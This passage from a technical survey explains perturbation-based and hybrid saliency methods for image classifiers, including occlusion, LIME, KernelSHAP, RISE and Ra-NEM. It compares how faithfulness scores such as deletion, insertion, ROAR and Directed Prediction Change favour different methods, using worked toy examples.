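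The argument complicates the idea that a gradient belongs to the function from inputs to outputs, because a classifier outputs both logits and probabilities. The probabilities determine its behaviour, while the logits also contain the added function g, which does not affect the probabilities. A black-box method is therefore unaffected by g if it receives only probabilities, but not if it receives logits, because hiding the corner pixel changes g and therefore every logit. Srinivas and Fleuret recommend that pixel-deletion tests measure the change in probability or accuracy, and never the change in logits alone.

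## Methods that change the input and watch the output

Perturbation methods hide parts of an input, run the model on what remains and calculate scores from the outputs. Most need only query access to the model. They differ in which parts they hide together and in how they turn the outputs into one score per feature. In the formulas below, the mask z has a 1 for each feature that is kept and a 0 for each feature that is replaced by its baseline, and f(z) is the model's output for the masked input.

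### Occlusion

The simplest method hides one region at a time. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) used it to check whether an image classifier locates the object or relies on the surroundings. A grey square slides across the image, and each position gets the score

f(whole image) − f(image with the square).

A negative score means that hiding the region raised the output, perhaps because the region is evidence for a rival class.

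*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) ran occlusion with a 64 × 64 pixel square that moved 8 pixels at a time. On a 224 × 224 image, this gives 21 positions in each direction, or 441 queries. A small square may hide too little to change the output, while a large one can't show which part of the hidden region was important. *Grad-CAM* (2016) compared squares from 10 to 90 pixels wide and chose 35 as a good compromise between sharp and smooth maps.

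### LIME and KernelSHAP

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, hides many parts at once. It first divides an image into superpixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels. (In a text, the parts are words.) It keeps a random selection of superpixels, greys out the rest and records the model's probability for the class. After many such queries, it fits a linear formula to the outputs,

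g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φ_M z_M,

where M is the number of parts. The coefficient φᵢ is the score of part i. The fit gives more weight to masked images that resemble the original: a mask at distance D has the weight exp(−D²/σ²), and the user chooses the width σ. To keep the explanation short, LIME selects the K most useful parts with a lasso, a kind of regression that sets weak coefficients to zero, and then fits the formula again using only those. Ribeiro and colleagues chose K = 10 for images. Petsiuk and colleagues ran LIME with 1,000 queries per image.

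Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, object that LIME's weights are only a rule of thumb. They propose weights that produce Shapley values, a concept from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. To calculate a Shapley value, start from the baseline, add the features one by one in a random order, and note how much the output changes when feature i arrives. The average over all orders is

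φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ],

where S runs over all sets of the other features. Lundberg and Lee show that no other additive scores have three properties together. The scores satisfy completeness (as in Integrated Gradients), a missing feature scores zero, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination.

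Their method, KernelSHAP, fits the same linear formula as LIME, but a mask that keeps |z| of the M features has the weight

(M − 1) / [ C(M, |z|) × |z| × (M − |z|) ],

where C(M, |z|) is the number of masks of that size. With ten features, a mask that keeps one of them has a weight of 0.1, and so does a mask that keeps nine, while a mask that keeps five has a weight of only 0.0014. LIME gives high weight only to masks that keep nearly everything. The difference has practical consequences: *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) reports that the choice of weights significantly affects how non-linear effects are shared among the features.

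Exact Shapley values require a query for every possible mask. With 49 patches, that would be more than 500 trillion queries, so KernelSHAP estimates the values from a sample of a few thousand masks.

### RISE, Sobol and HSIC

RISE doesn't fit a formula. Petsiuk and colleagues draw a 7 × 7 grid and keep each cell with a probability of one half. They enlarge the grid with smooth interpolation to slightly more than the size of the image and cut out a window at a random offset, so that the cell edges fall in different places each time. Multiplying the image by this mask dims the hidden areas to black. After N queries, the score of pixel i is

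S(i) = (1 / Np) × Σₙ f(zₙ) zₙ(i),

where p = ½ is the chance of keeping a cell. If one ignores the partial dimming at the edges, as *Explaining by Removing* (2020) notes, this is the average output over the masks that keep the pixel. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks for VGG16 and 8,000 for ResNet-50. In one photograph of several sheep, ResNet-50 also detected a cow, and the RISE map for "cow" highlighted the only black sheep.

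The grid gives a coarser map than masking every pixel independently would, but it avoids scattered small changes, which can distort a network's output, and greatly reduces the number of possible masks. Its cells are 32 pixels wide, as coarse as Grad-CAM's in the same network.

Two later methods get more information from each query. *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (Fel, Cadène and colleagues, 2021) dims regions by random amounts and calculates how much of the variance in the output is due to each region, alone or in interaction with others. This takes N(d + 2) queries for d regions, or 3,936 for an 11 × 11 grid with N = 32. *Making Sense of Dependence* (Novello, Fel and Vigouroux, 2022) measures statistical dependence with the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). In effect, it compares the whole distribution of outputs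 when a patch is visible with the distribution when it is hidden, and a patch scores zero if the two are the same. Every query provides information about all 49 patches of a 7 × 7 grid, so the method uses only 764 or 1,536 queries. Neither variance nor dependence has a sign, so these scores don't show whether a region raised or lowered the output. Fel and colleagues offer a variant that takes the sign from occlusion.

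### One example for both kinds of method

Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, use a small function to show that gradients and perturbations can fail in the same way. With a third, irrelevant input added, it is

f(x₁, x₂, x₃) = min(1, x₁ + x₂).

The input is (1, 1, 1), the baseline is 0 for each feature, and the output is 1. Features x₁ and x₂ are like two eyes, either of which is enough for a model to recognise a face, and x₃ is like a piece of the wall behind the face.

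The plain gradient is 0 for all three features because the function levels off at 1, and x₁ + x₂ = 2 is well past that point. Occlusion also gives all three a score of 0. Hiding x₁ leaves the output at min(1, 0 + 1) = 1, and so does hiding x₂. Both methods therefore give the eyes no more importance than the wall.

Integrated Gradients follows the straight line from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 1). The gradient for x₁ is 1 on the first half of the line, until x₁ + x₂ reaches 1, and 0 on the second half. It averages ½, so x₁ scores ½, as does x₂. Shapley values give the same scores. Whichever eye is added first raises the output from 0 to 1, and the other adds nothing. Each eye comes before the other in half of the orders, so each scores ½. The wall scores 0 under both methods.

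If RISE keeps each feature with probability one half, it gives x₁ and x₂ a score of 1, since the output is always 1 when either is visible. It gives x₃ a score of 0.75, because when x₃ is visible the output is still 1 unless the mask hides both x₁ and x₂, which happens a quarter of the time. An irrelevant feature therefore scores the average output over all masks rather than zero, and only the differences between scores are informative.

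LIME's scores depend on how it weights the masks. If all masks have equal weight, the scores are ½, ½ and 0. If σ is very small, masks that hide more than one feature get almost no weight, and LIME scores every feature 0, as occlusion does.

Unlike f, the function g(x₁, x₂, x₃) = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) is positive only when both eyes are present, but it is also 1 at the input and 0 at the baseline.

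| Method | Access | Scores for f (either eye is enough) | Scores for g (both eyes needed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | White-box | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0 |
| Occlusion | Black-box | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0 |
| Integrated Gradients | White-box | ½, ½, 0 | ½, ½, 0 |
| Shapley values | Black-box | ½, ½, 0 | ½, ½, 0 |
| RISE, half kept | Black-box | 1, 1, 0.75 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.25 |

What a method measures matters more here than its access to the model. The gradient and occlusion both measure the effect of changing one feature while the others stay fixed. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values both divide the total difference from the baseline among the features. None of these results is wrong. Someone who wants to know whether covering one eye would defeat the face recogniser needs the 0 that occlusion gives for f. The ½ would mislead them, but it is the right number for showing which features the output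 came from. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values give the same result for f and g, though, while the gradient and occlusion give different ones.

The pairs don't always agree. For x₁ × x₂², Integrated Gradients gives ⅓ of the credit to x₁ and ⅔ to x₂, while Shapley values give ½ to each because their calculation only switches features fully on or off. But a user who can only query the model could also try intermediate values, so even this difference comes from how the methods are defined, not from access to gradients.

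### Where perturbation scores go wrong

The choice of parts limits what any of these methods can find. Petsiuk and colleagues attribute LIME's weaker maps to superpixels, which follow edges in the image and may not match the regions the model uses. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". No set of patches could capture this, because the colour is everywhere and hiding a patch removes almost none of the evidence. But smaller parts are not always better. Alkhatib and Lowry (2025), in *Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers*, looked for small sets of features that were enough to preserve a model's prediction. Superpixels worked better for this than single pixels, which tend to leave scattered fragments of the image.

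Users must also choose how much of the input to hide at once, and the best amount varies with the task. Fel and colleagues tested the Sobol method on film reviews by removing the top-scored words and measuring the effect on the classifier. It did worse than occlusion, which hides one word at a time. They attributed this to the Sobol method's masks, which removed half of the words on average, often including those that determined the classification. With masks that removed far fewer words, the Sobol method did about as well as occlusion.

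Methods that draw random masks also have sampling error. Two runs of LIME on the same input can produce different scores, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook the uncertainty in LIME's fitted model. The plain gradient has no sampling error, because computing it twice gives the same map.

A rough calculation shows why RISE needs so many queries. Suppose the model's confidence varies from mask to mask with a standard deviation of 0.3. About 4,000 of 8,000 masks keep any given cell, so the standard error of the cell's score is about 0.3/√4,000, or 0.005. If the true scores of two cells differ by 0.003, RISE will put them in the wrong order roughly a quarter of the time.

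Using 500 ImageNet photographs, Fel and colleagues compared each method's map with its own map after 10,000 queries. After 1,000 queries, the rank correlation was 0.8 for Sobol and 0.65 for RISE. After 7,000, it was 0.97 for Sobol but still only 0.73 for RISE. A typical RISE map therefore probably contains a fair amount of random variation, especially in the order of its less important regions. Petsiuk and colleagues concede that some of their maps are noisy for this reason. Their average benchmark results hardly changed across three runs, but an average over thousands of images can be stable even when the individual maps are not.

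Interactions are harder to show, because a map has only one number for each feature. Occlusion misses evidence when other parts of the image can substitute for it, as with the two eyes. Methods that hide several parts at once do detect such evidence, but they include it in the scores of the separate parts. The HSIC method can also score pairs of patches without further queries. In a photograph of a puma, Novello and colleagues found that the interaction between the left and right whiskers scored 9.2, while the most important single patch, around the eye and forehead, scored 8.2. They picked this image to illustrate the idea, and they note that many images show no significant interactions.

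The most serious objection is that these methods can create off-distribution inputs. A photograph with half its area blacked out is unlike anything in the training data, so the model's response to it may reveal little about how it handled the original. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that a classifier might label an oval region on a plain background as a balloon. Alkhatib and Lowry describe two alternatives to filling the gaps with a fixed baseline. One draws values at random from the data, regardless of the visible features, which can also create impossible combinations. The other draws values that fit the visible features.

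The second alternative keeps the inputs realistic but changes the meaning of the scores. In the example with the two eyes, suppose x₃ always equals x₁ in the data. Then knowing x₃ is enough to fill in x₁ correctly, so x₃ receives the same Shapley value as x₁ even though the model does not use x₃. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether the user wants to know which inputs the model uses or which inputs carry information about its output. Filling in realistic values also requires a second model, which may make mistakes.

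Some white-box methods share this problem. Integrated Gradients computes gradients at dimmed versions of the photograph, between a black baseline and the original, and the network may never have seen such images in training. The plain gradient avoids the problem because it is computed only at the original input. Both white-box and black-box explanations can be manipulated. Sarpong and Commey note that an adversary, such as the model's own designer, can produce arbitrary maps while barely changing the predictions.

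### Hybrids

Several methods hide parts of the input but use the model's internals to decide what to hide. Score-CAM, for example, stretches each activation map of a convolutional layer to the size of the image, uses it as a mask to dim parts of the image, and runs the model on the result. It then weights each map by the resulting class score, whereas Grad-CAM uses the average gradient. Score-CAM needs one query per activation map, or 2,048 for the last convolutional layer of ResNet-50. Someone who sees only the model's outputs can't run it, because they have no activation maps.

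Other methods search for the best mask. Sarpong and Commey describe the original version, by Fong and Vedaldi. If m(i) is the share of pixel i that the mask removes, the method looks for the mask that minimises

f(image after removal) + λ Σ m(i) + μ TV(m).

The first term favours masks that remove the evidence for the class. The second penalises large masks, and the third, the total variation, penalises ragged ones. The user sets λ and μ. The mask has one value per pixel, so testing changes one at a time would take far too many queries. The search instead follows the gradient of the output with respect to the mask. The successor method, extremal perturbations, fixes the mask's area instead of penalising its size, and searches for the region of that area with the greatest effect. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) calls this method Smooth Pixel Mask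 and sets the area to 10% of the image.

These searches need a forward and a backward pass at every step. Fel and colleagues found that one explanation on ResNet-50 took 26 seconds with extremal perturbations and 13 with RISE, so internal access does not always save time. The result of a search also depends on its objective. In the example with the two eyes, bringing f to 0 requires removing both eyes, while keeping it at 1 requires only one of them. If the mask has room for only one feature, the choice of eye is arbitrary.

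Information bottleneck attribution uses random noise instead of black or blur, and usually adds it to the activations of an intermediate layer. The method adjusts the amount of noise at each location, again by following gradients, to block as much information as possible without losing the prediction. The less noise a location can take, the higher its importance score. This search also starts from scratch for every image.

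A trained mask predictor does the searching in advance. Møller and colleagues' Ra-NEM attaches a second network, the masking network, to the model. The masking network doesn't see the image. It reads the model's hidden states (the activations of its intermediate layers) and produces a score for every pixel. During training, the model's own weights stay fixed, and each step goes as follows:

1. The model processes a training image, and the masking network scores the pixels.
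2. The method picks a random number k, adds random noise to the scores and keeps the k pixels that come out highest. The noise gives lower-ranked pixels an occasional chance.
3. It replaces the other pixels with black, blur or noise, and runs the model on the result.
4. It adjusts the masking network to raise the model's probability for the class it had originally chosen. The gradients for this pass backwards through the model.

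Selecting the top k pixels is an all-or-nothing step with no useful gradient, so Ra-NEM uses the strict selection in the forward pass and a smooth approximation to it in the backward pass. Because k ranges over all sizes, training in effect maximises the area under the curve of the model's confidence as pixels appear in order of score, highest first. This area is the insertion score, a common test of saliency methods, so Ra-NEM has an advantage over most of its rivals on that test.

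Møller and colleagues trained Ra-NEM on 10,000 unlabelled images, which took about 12 minutes for ResNet-50. Explaining a new image then takes one forward pass through both networks, without gradients or altered images, and is faster than computing a plain gradient map. But the result is only a prediction of what perturbations would show, and the method doesn't test it by perturbing the new image. Møller and colleagues acknowledge that this sometimes leads Ra-NEM to highlight the wrong area.

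They also report that its maps change almost completely when the model's weights are randomized, and they take this as evidence that it hasn't merely learned to outline objects. This evidence seems weaker than they suggest, because random weights scramble the hidden states that the masking network reads, so its maps would change even if it had only learned to outline objects.

| Method | What it alters | Internal access | Work for each new image |
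|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | Pixels | None | 4,000 to 8,000 queries |
| Score-CAM | Pixels | Activations | One query per activation map |
| Smooth Pixel Mask | Pixels | Gradients | A search with many forward and backward passes |
| Information bottleneck attribution | Usually activations | Activations and gradients | A search with many forward and backward passes |
| Ra-NEM | Pixels, during training only | Activations, plus gradients during training | One forward pass |

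Møller and colleagues divide saliency methods into "gradient-based" and "occlusion-based", and count RISE, Smooth Pixel Mask and information bottleneck attribution as occlusion-based. Of these three, only RISE is a black-box method. The label means that a method defines importance by hiding information, whatever access to the model it needs. If occlusion-based methods win a comparison, that supports measuring the effects of removal, but it doesn't show that black-box access is enough.

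## How faithfulness is scored and which methods each score favours

Most faithfulness scores use erasure, which means removing the features that a saliency map ranks highly and checking whether the output changes. These scores are therefore perturbation experiments themselves. Like perturbation-based saliency methods, they need a baseline and risk creating off-distribution inputs.

### Deletion and insertion

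The two most common scores use only the order in which a map ranks the features. To calculate the deletion score, a program replaces the features with a baseline, highest-ranked first, and records the model's output f after each step. To calculate the insertion score, it starts with an input that consists entirely of the baseline and restores the original features in the same order. With L steps in total,

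deletion = (1/L) Σₖ f(input without its top k features),

insertion = (1/L) Σₖ f(baseline with the top k features restored).

Both averages approximate the area under the curve of the output against the number of features changed. A low deletion score means the output fell quickly, and a high insertion score means it rose quickly. Sarpong and Commey compare both curves with those produced by changing features in a random order.

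In the earlier example of two eyes and a piece of wall, the output is min(1, x₁ + x₂) and x₃ is the wall. A map that ranks both eyes above the wall produces outputs of 1, 0 and 0 under deletion, for a score of ⅓, and 1, 1 and 1 under insertion, for a score of 1. A map that ranks the wall first scores ⅔ on both tests, which is worse in each case. Only the order counts, so Integrated Gradients and RISE do equally well, even though RISE gives the wall 0.75 and Integrated Gradients gives it 0. The plain gradient and occlusion give all three features 0, so their scores depend on how the program breaks ties.

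Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, point out that restoring the top k features is the same as removing all the others. Insertion therefore tests whether the lowest-ranked features are dispensable, while the early steps of deletion test whether the highest-ranked ones are needed. The insertion-minus-deletion score combines the two tests. In the example, the better map scores 1 − ⅓ = ⅔ and the worse one scores 0.

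Some researchers delete pixels until none are left, but Gevaert and colleagues stop at 15% because the image becomes less and less like the training data. They also record the logit rather than the probability, a choice that Srinivas and Fleuret advised against.

### μFidelity and infidelity

Two other scores also use the size of the attributions. An overview by the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) describes a family of tests that perturb features without following the map's ranking, then compare the actual change in output with the change the map predicts.

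For μFidelity, a program picks a random set S of features, always of the same size, replaces them with the baseline and records the drop in output. After many such sets, it calculates

μFidelity = corr( Σ φᵢ over S, f(x) − f(x without S) ),

where φᵢ is the map's score for feature i and corr is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation across the sets. The best possible result is 1. Stassin, Englebert and colleagues, in *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods for Computer Vision*, call the same score Faithfulness Correlation. Adding a constant to every φᵢ makes no difference, so RISE's offset is harmless here too. But a map without signs, such as one from the HSIC method, loses marks wherever hiding a feature raises the output.

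Infidelity replaces the correlation with a squared error. If π(x) is a randomly changed copy of the input,

infidelity = average of [ (x − π(x))·φ − (f(x) − f(π(x))) ]²,

and lower is better. The formula treats the map as a set of slopes. It multiplies each feature's change by its score, adds up the results, and compares the total with what happened.

Suppose the model is f = −x₁ − 2x₂ and the input is (−4, −1), so the output is 4 + 2 = 6. The gradient is (−1, −2), and gradient times input is (4, 2). Raising x₁ by 0.5 lowers the output to 5.5. The gradient predicts this fall of 0.5, so its error is 0. Gradient times input, read as slopes, predicts a rise of 2, so its squared error is 2.5², or 6.25. Gradient times input still correctly gives the two features' contributions to the output of 6, but these contributions don't predict the effect of small changes. Infidelity can also test other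 changes, such as replacement with a baseline, so an infidelity result means little unless the paper states which perturbation it used.

### Remove and retrain

Hooker and colleagues designed ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", to deal with the off-distribution problem. The procedure has four steps:

1. Make a saliency map for every image in the training and test sets.
2. Replace the top-ranked share of pixels in each image, say 50%, with the average colour of the dataset.
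3. Train a new network of the same design on the altered images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images.

The result is a loss of accuracy,

ROAR loss = accuracy of the original network − accuracy of the retrained network,

and a larger loss counts in the method's favour. The new network has seen blanked-out pixels throughout its training, so they no longer surprise it. But someone has to train a network for every method and every share of pixels. As Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, note, ROAR also can't score an individual map, only a method as a whole.

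In 2022, Rong and colleagues proposed a successor, ROAD ("remove and debias"), which needs less computation because it does not retrain the network. It fills each removed pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise, so that the removed regions blend into the image, and then measures how far the original network's accuracy falls.

| Score | Better result | What it uses from the map | What it rewards |
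|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Lower | Order | Finding features whose loss quickly breaks the prediction |
| Insertion | Higher | Order | Finding a small set of features that is enough for the prediction |
| Insertion minus deletion | Higher | Order | Both of these |
| μFidelity | Higher, up to 1 | Relative sizes and signs | Scores that add up as the effects of removal do |
| Infidelity | Lower | Exact sizes and signs | Predicting the effect of the chosen perturbation |
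| ROAR | Larger loss of accuracy | Order | Finding all the information that a new network could use |
| ROAD | Larger loss of accuracy | Order | Finding features the original network needs, with smoother gaps |

### The baseline can decide the ranking

*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) tested more than 15 saliency methods on a ResNet-50 network, using more than 2,000 ImageNet photographs. It calculated the deletion score with different baselines, which are the values that replace deleted pixels. The baselines were noise, single colours such as black or the dataset's average, the image's own average colour, and versions of the image with shuffled pixels or scrambled frequencies.

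The ranking of the methods changed greatly with the baseline, and the same happened on a vision transformer, a newer type of image network. An author could therefore choose a baseline that favours their own method, deliberately or not. Insertion gave much steadier rankings on ResNet-50, though less so on the transformer. Blücher and colleagues had proposed the insertion-minus-deletion score as a remedy, but Picard and colleagues found that it also depended on the baseline. They suspect it looked stable in the earlier work only because the baselines there left much of the image's information in place.

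Picard and colleagues then show that the problem exists even for a linear model, f(x) = w·x + b. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad both return the weights w. Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline, occlusion and RISE all rank features by wᵢxᵢ. RISE's score for feature i is b + ½(w·x + wᵢxᵢ), in which only wᵢxᵢ differs between features.

Their first proposition is that gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and RISE get the best possible deletion score when features are removed by setting them to zero. Zeroing feature i lowers the output by wᵢxᵢ at that step and every later one, so the reduction counts more times in the average if the feature is removed earlier. Removing features in descending order of wᵢxᵢ therefore gives the lowest average.

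Under the second proposition, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad are the best methods when features are removed by adding random noise drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. The noise raises a feature by ½ on average, which changes the output by ½wᵢ whatever the value of xᵢ, so the best order of features depends only on the weights.

The model f = −x₁ − 2x₂ at (−4, −1) shows both results. The table gives the average output at each step:

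| Order of removal | Setting to zero | Adding noise |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ first | 6 → 2 → 0 (deletion score 1) | 6 → 5.5 → 4.5 (deletion score 5) |
| x₂ first | 6 → 4 → 0 (deletion score 2) | 6 → 5 → 4.5 (deletion score 4.75) |

Gradient times input is (4, 2), so it ranks x₁ first and scores higher when the test removes a feature by setting it to zero. The gradient's entries have magnitudes 1 and 2, so it ranks x₂ first and scores higher when the test replaces the feature with noise. Both maps describe this model perfectly, but which one scores higher depends on how the test removes features.

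The second proposition needs a correction, however. Picard and colleagues' proof puts the highest signed weight first, but the output falls fastest if the most negative weight goes first. The size of the gradient gives the right order in the example only because both weights are negative. With positive weights, the added noise would raise the output, and the best order would start with the smallest weight. With noise centred on zero, the average output of a linear model wouldn't change. The main point still holds, because the best order depends only on w under noise but on both w and x under zeroing.

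These results depend on whether the method and the test make the same kind of change to the input, and have little to do with access to the model's internals. Of the four best methods under zeroing, two are white-box and two are black-box. Picard and colleagues show that the same methods are also best for insertion.

### Off-distribution images distort the scores

In theory, insertion should depend on the baseline as much as deletion does, but its rankings looked stable on ResNet-50. Picard and colleagues offer an explanation. At each step of both tests, they measured how unfamiliar the altered image was to the network by taking the distance between its activations and the closest match among those for the training images. On average, 80% of the insertion score came from images that were clearly off-distribution. For deletion, 80% of the score came from images that were still fairly normal,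 because most of the area under the deletion curve comes from the first few steps.

An insertion test begins with a blank or noisy picture, so it favours maps that restore something recognisable in the fewest steps. The score may therefore reflect how the network handles mostly empty images more than why it classified the original as it did. The rankings are stable, but a score can consistently measure the wrong thing.

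Novello and colleagues describe a related bias toward smooth or sharp maps. They ran their HSIC method on 1,000 ImageNet images with grids of different sizes, and averaged the results over 27 runs that varied the number of samples and how they were drawn. As the grid became finer, the deletion score improved from 0.097 to 0.090, while the insertion score worsened from 0.402 to 0.340. Maps that pinpoint a few critical spots do better on deletion, while maps that spread their scores over a wider area do better on insertion. They think this explains why RISE does so well on insertion and their own method does so well on deletion, the score they prefer.

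Deletion has off-distribution problems of its own. In *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs*, Nieradzik, Stephani and Keuper (2024) included a map of random numbers as a check. Averaged over five networks and three datasets, the random map had a deletion score of 0.302, better than Grad-CAM's 0.310 because lower is better. Removing pixels at random scatters black dots over the whole image, which can confuse a network faster than a single black patch over the object. A noisy gradient map scatters its top pixels similarly. Stassin and colleagues warn that gradient-based methods with such scattered maps will usually beat all others on such faithfulness scores. They recommend comparing only methods whose maps look similar.

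Plain gradients and Integrated Gradients, both white-box methods, produce speckled maps, while RISE and Grad-CAM produce smooth ones. A pixel-by-pixel deletion test can favour the first two methods because of the texture of their maps. Removing whole patches should reduce this advantage.

### When the test repeats what the method does

The opposite complaint is that these scores favour perturbation methods. RISE measures the model's output when random parts of an image are visible against black, and insertion with a black baseline does nearly the same with the top-ranked parts. Gradient methods do nothing similar. RISE may therefore score higher because of this resemblance rather than because it explains the network better. Picard and colleagues argue more generally that a method is more aligned with the score the closer it comes to choosing the best order of removal for a given baseline.

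Tomsett and colleagues tested a measure called "faithfulness", which changes one pixel at a time and correlates the drop in output with the map's score for that pixel. Occlusion with a one-pixel square and the same baseline would get a perfect 1 on every image, because its map consists of exactly those drops. The insertion score also clearly favours Ra-NEM, which trains its masking network to raise that score. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, by Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, cites work by Wang and Wang that treats the removal test as an objective to optimise. The resulting removal orders change the prediction as much as possible but no longer reflect how the model behaves.

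White-box methods can benefit in the same way if they are built around a baseline. *The Directed Prediction Change* (Iselborn, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2025) proves that a method is optimal in a removal test if its scores add up to the exact effect of replacing any set of features with the test's baseline, and if its ranking stays the same as features are removed. Integrated Gradients meets the first condition on linear models. The plain gradient does not, and in the paper's experiments it did barely better than random scores, even on linear models, where it equals the model's weights.

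Tests that use gradients have the opposite bias. Nieradzik and colleagues replaced blanking with a tiny adversarial attack. They change every pixel by one brightness level out of 255, in the direction that, according to the gradient, increases the network's loss. They then undo the changes in the order given by the map, and a good map restores the network's confidence quickly. The images look normal throughout. Confidence rose or held steady at 97% of steps, whereas in the deletion test it fell or held steady at only 65%. The random map came last on all 15 combinations of network and dataset, compared with 2 out of 15 under deletion.

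SmoothGrad and the plain gradient predictably scored best in this test. Undoing the change at pixel i reduces the loss by about 1/255 times the size of the gradient at that pixel. As long as the gradient stays roughly constant over such small changes, ranking pixels by gradient size gives close to the best possible order. Nieradzik and colleagues conclude that SmoothGrad is the best method currently available, but their test favours gradient methods at least as much as deletion favours occlusion.

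How much it matters that a test resembles a method depends on the claim. If a user wants to know what the network would do without a region, a method that measures exactly that shouldn't be marked down for it. Cai and colleagues even argue that the test should use the same baseline as the method, because the method's scores are meaningful only relative to that baseline. But a researcher who claims that one method describes the network better in general can't rely on a test that repeats what the method does. Better results on several tests that make different kinds of change would be much better evidence.

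### Attempts at a fairer test

The simplest remedy is to repeat the test with several baselines, as Stassin and colleagues recommend. This reveals when a result depends on one favourable choice. But it won't always produce a single winner, because the best map can change with the baseline, as Picard and colleagues' linear example shows.

Another option is to fill the gaps with something realistic. Picard and colleagues say a good baseline should remove information about the object while keeping the image similar to those the network was trained on. Existing baselines do better on one aim by doing worse on the other. Some don't even remove the information, since a ResNet-50 confidently assigned classes to images containing only the baseline.

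Inpainting, in which a second model fills the removed regions with plausible content, keeps the image realistic but can restore the evidence that was removed. Picard and colleagues give the example of a network that recognises a husky by the snow behind it. A correct map ranks the snow first, but when the test removes the snow, the inpainting model adds more. The output barely changes, so the correct map gets a bad score. In another example, one map selected random pixels and the other selected a structured region, but the inpainting model rebuilt much the same picture from both, and the two maps got identical deletion scores.

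Picard and colleagues instead create a baseline image for each network by searching for one that brings the activations just before the final layer as close to zero as possible. The aim is an image with nothing the network can use to choose a class. This baseline removed more information than the usual ones while staying closer to the training data. The images differ greatly between networks, and the search may not find the best one. The search requires activations and gradients, so a user with only black-box access couldn't run it. Internal access may therefore help to test explanations even where it isn't needed to produce them.

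Retraining gets the network used to blank pixels, but the test then evaluates a new network instead of the original. Gevaert and colleagues object that ROAR measures which pixels carry information in the data, not which ones the original model used. In the two-eyes example, suppose a model uses only the left eye and a correct map highlights it. After the left eye is removed, a new network can learn to use the right one, and its accuracy may not fall at all. The shape of the removed region can also reveal the class. Gevaert and colleagues left ROAR out of their benchmark for these reasons.

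Cai and colleagues object to how ROAR handles features with negative scores. In ROAR tests on three small image datasets with 90% of the pixels removed, they found that the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients all did worse than random removal, as Hooker and colleagues had reported. They attribute these results to the negatively scored features. For example, a husky's pointed ears might be stronger evidence for "wolf" and so get a negative score for "husky". ROAR removes the highest scores first, so the ears stay in the image. Once the better evidence is gone, a new network can learn to recognise huskies by their ears, and its high accuracy makes the map look less faithful.

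The proposed remedy is to keep the top-ranked features, remove the rest and retrain, so a good map now leads to high accuracy. The fastest version retrains only the network's final layer, using 10% of the images and 10% of the training rounds, which makes it about 100 times faster. The retrained network also stays closer to the model the map was meant to explain, because its other layers don't change.

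Their case for the new tests is partly circular, though. They expected Integrated Gradients to win for theoretical reasons and took its win on the small datasets as a sign that the tests work. They also replaced pixels with the same baseline that Integrated Gradients used. They tested only gradient-based methods, so their results can't show whether retraining would favour black-box or white-box methods.

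### A removal test for gradients

Iselborn and colleagues designed Directed Prediction Change (DPC) for methods that describe small changes around the input, such as the plain gradient. An ordinary removal test favours an explanation if removing a high-scoring feature lowers the output. But a positive gradient means only that raising the feature raises the output. If the feature's value lies below the baseline, replacing it with the baseline raises the output, and the test wrongly counts this against the gradient.

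DPC corrects each step for direction:

DPC = sign(score of the feature) × sign(change in the feature) × change in the output.

The DPC product is positive whenever the output moves in the direction predicted from the score. In the model f = −x₁ − 2x₂ at (−4, −1), both gradients are negative, which counts as evidence against the output in an ordinary removal test. Setting x₁ to zero raises x₁ by 4 and lowers the output by 4, as expected from a negative gradient, so DPC for this step is (−1) × (+1) × (−4) = 4. The final score combines the results of removing features from highest to lowest and from lowest to highest.

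Iselborn and colleagues tested DPC on photographs of skin lesions and on credit records with 20 features, with one linear model and one neural network for each. Across 4,744 settings of seven methods, the ordinary test favoured methods built around a baseline, while DPC generally favoured the gradient and related methods. On the linear credit model, DeepLiftSHAP, a baseline method that approximates Shapley values, often did worse than random scores under DPC. DPC has therefore largely reversed the bias rather than removed it. Iselborn and colleagues accept this and recommend reporting both results, each for the kind of method it suits.

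Local infidelity, which uses small random noise, should measure much the same property as DPC. Excluding LIME, the rank correlation between the two scores was between −0.42 and −0.71 on the four models. A negative correlation indicates agreement, because low infidelity and high DPC are both good. Agreement was less consistent across different LIME settings, with correlations from −0.83 to +0.70. Iselborn and colleagues attribute the mismatch to infidelity, but their evidence seems too weak to rule out a problem with DPC.

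DPC's clearest advantage is that it needs fewer runs of the model than infidelity. On the lesion images, DPC took 40 runs per image, while infidelity took 640 to give a reliable result. Infidelity depends on random samples, and with few of them the uncertainty was larger than the differences between methods. DPC uses no random sampling. It worked less well on images than on credit records. One likely reason is that each step changes thousands of pixels at once, so the program has to add up scores and changes that may point in different directions before it takes their signs.

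### How far the scores agree

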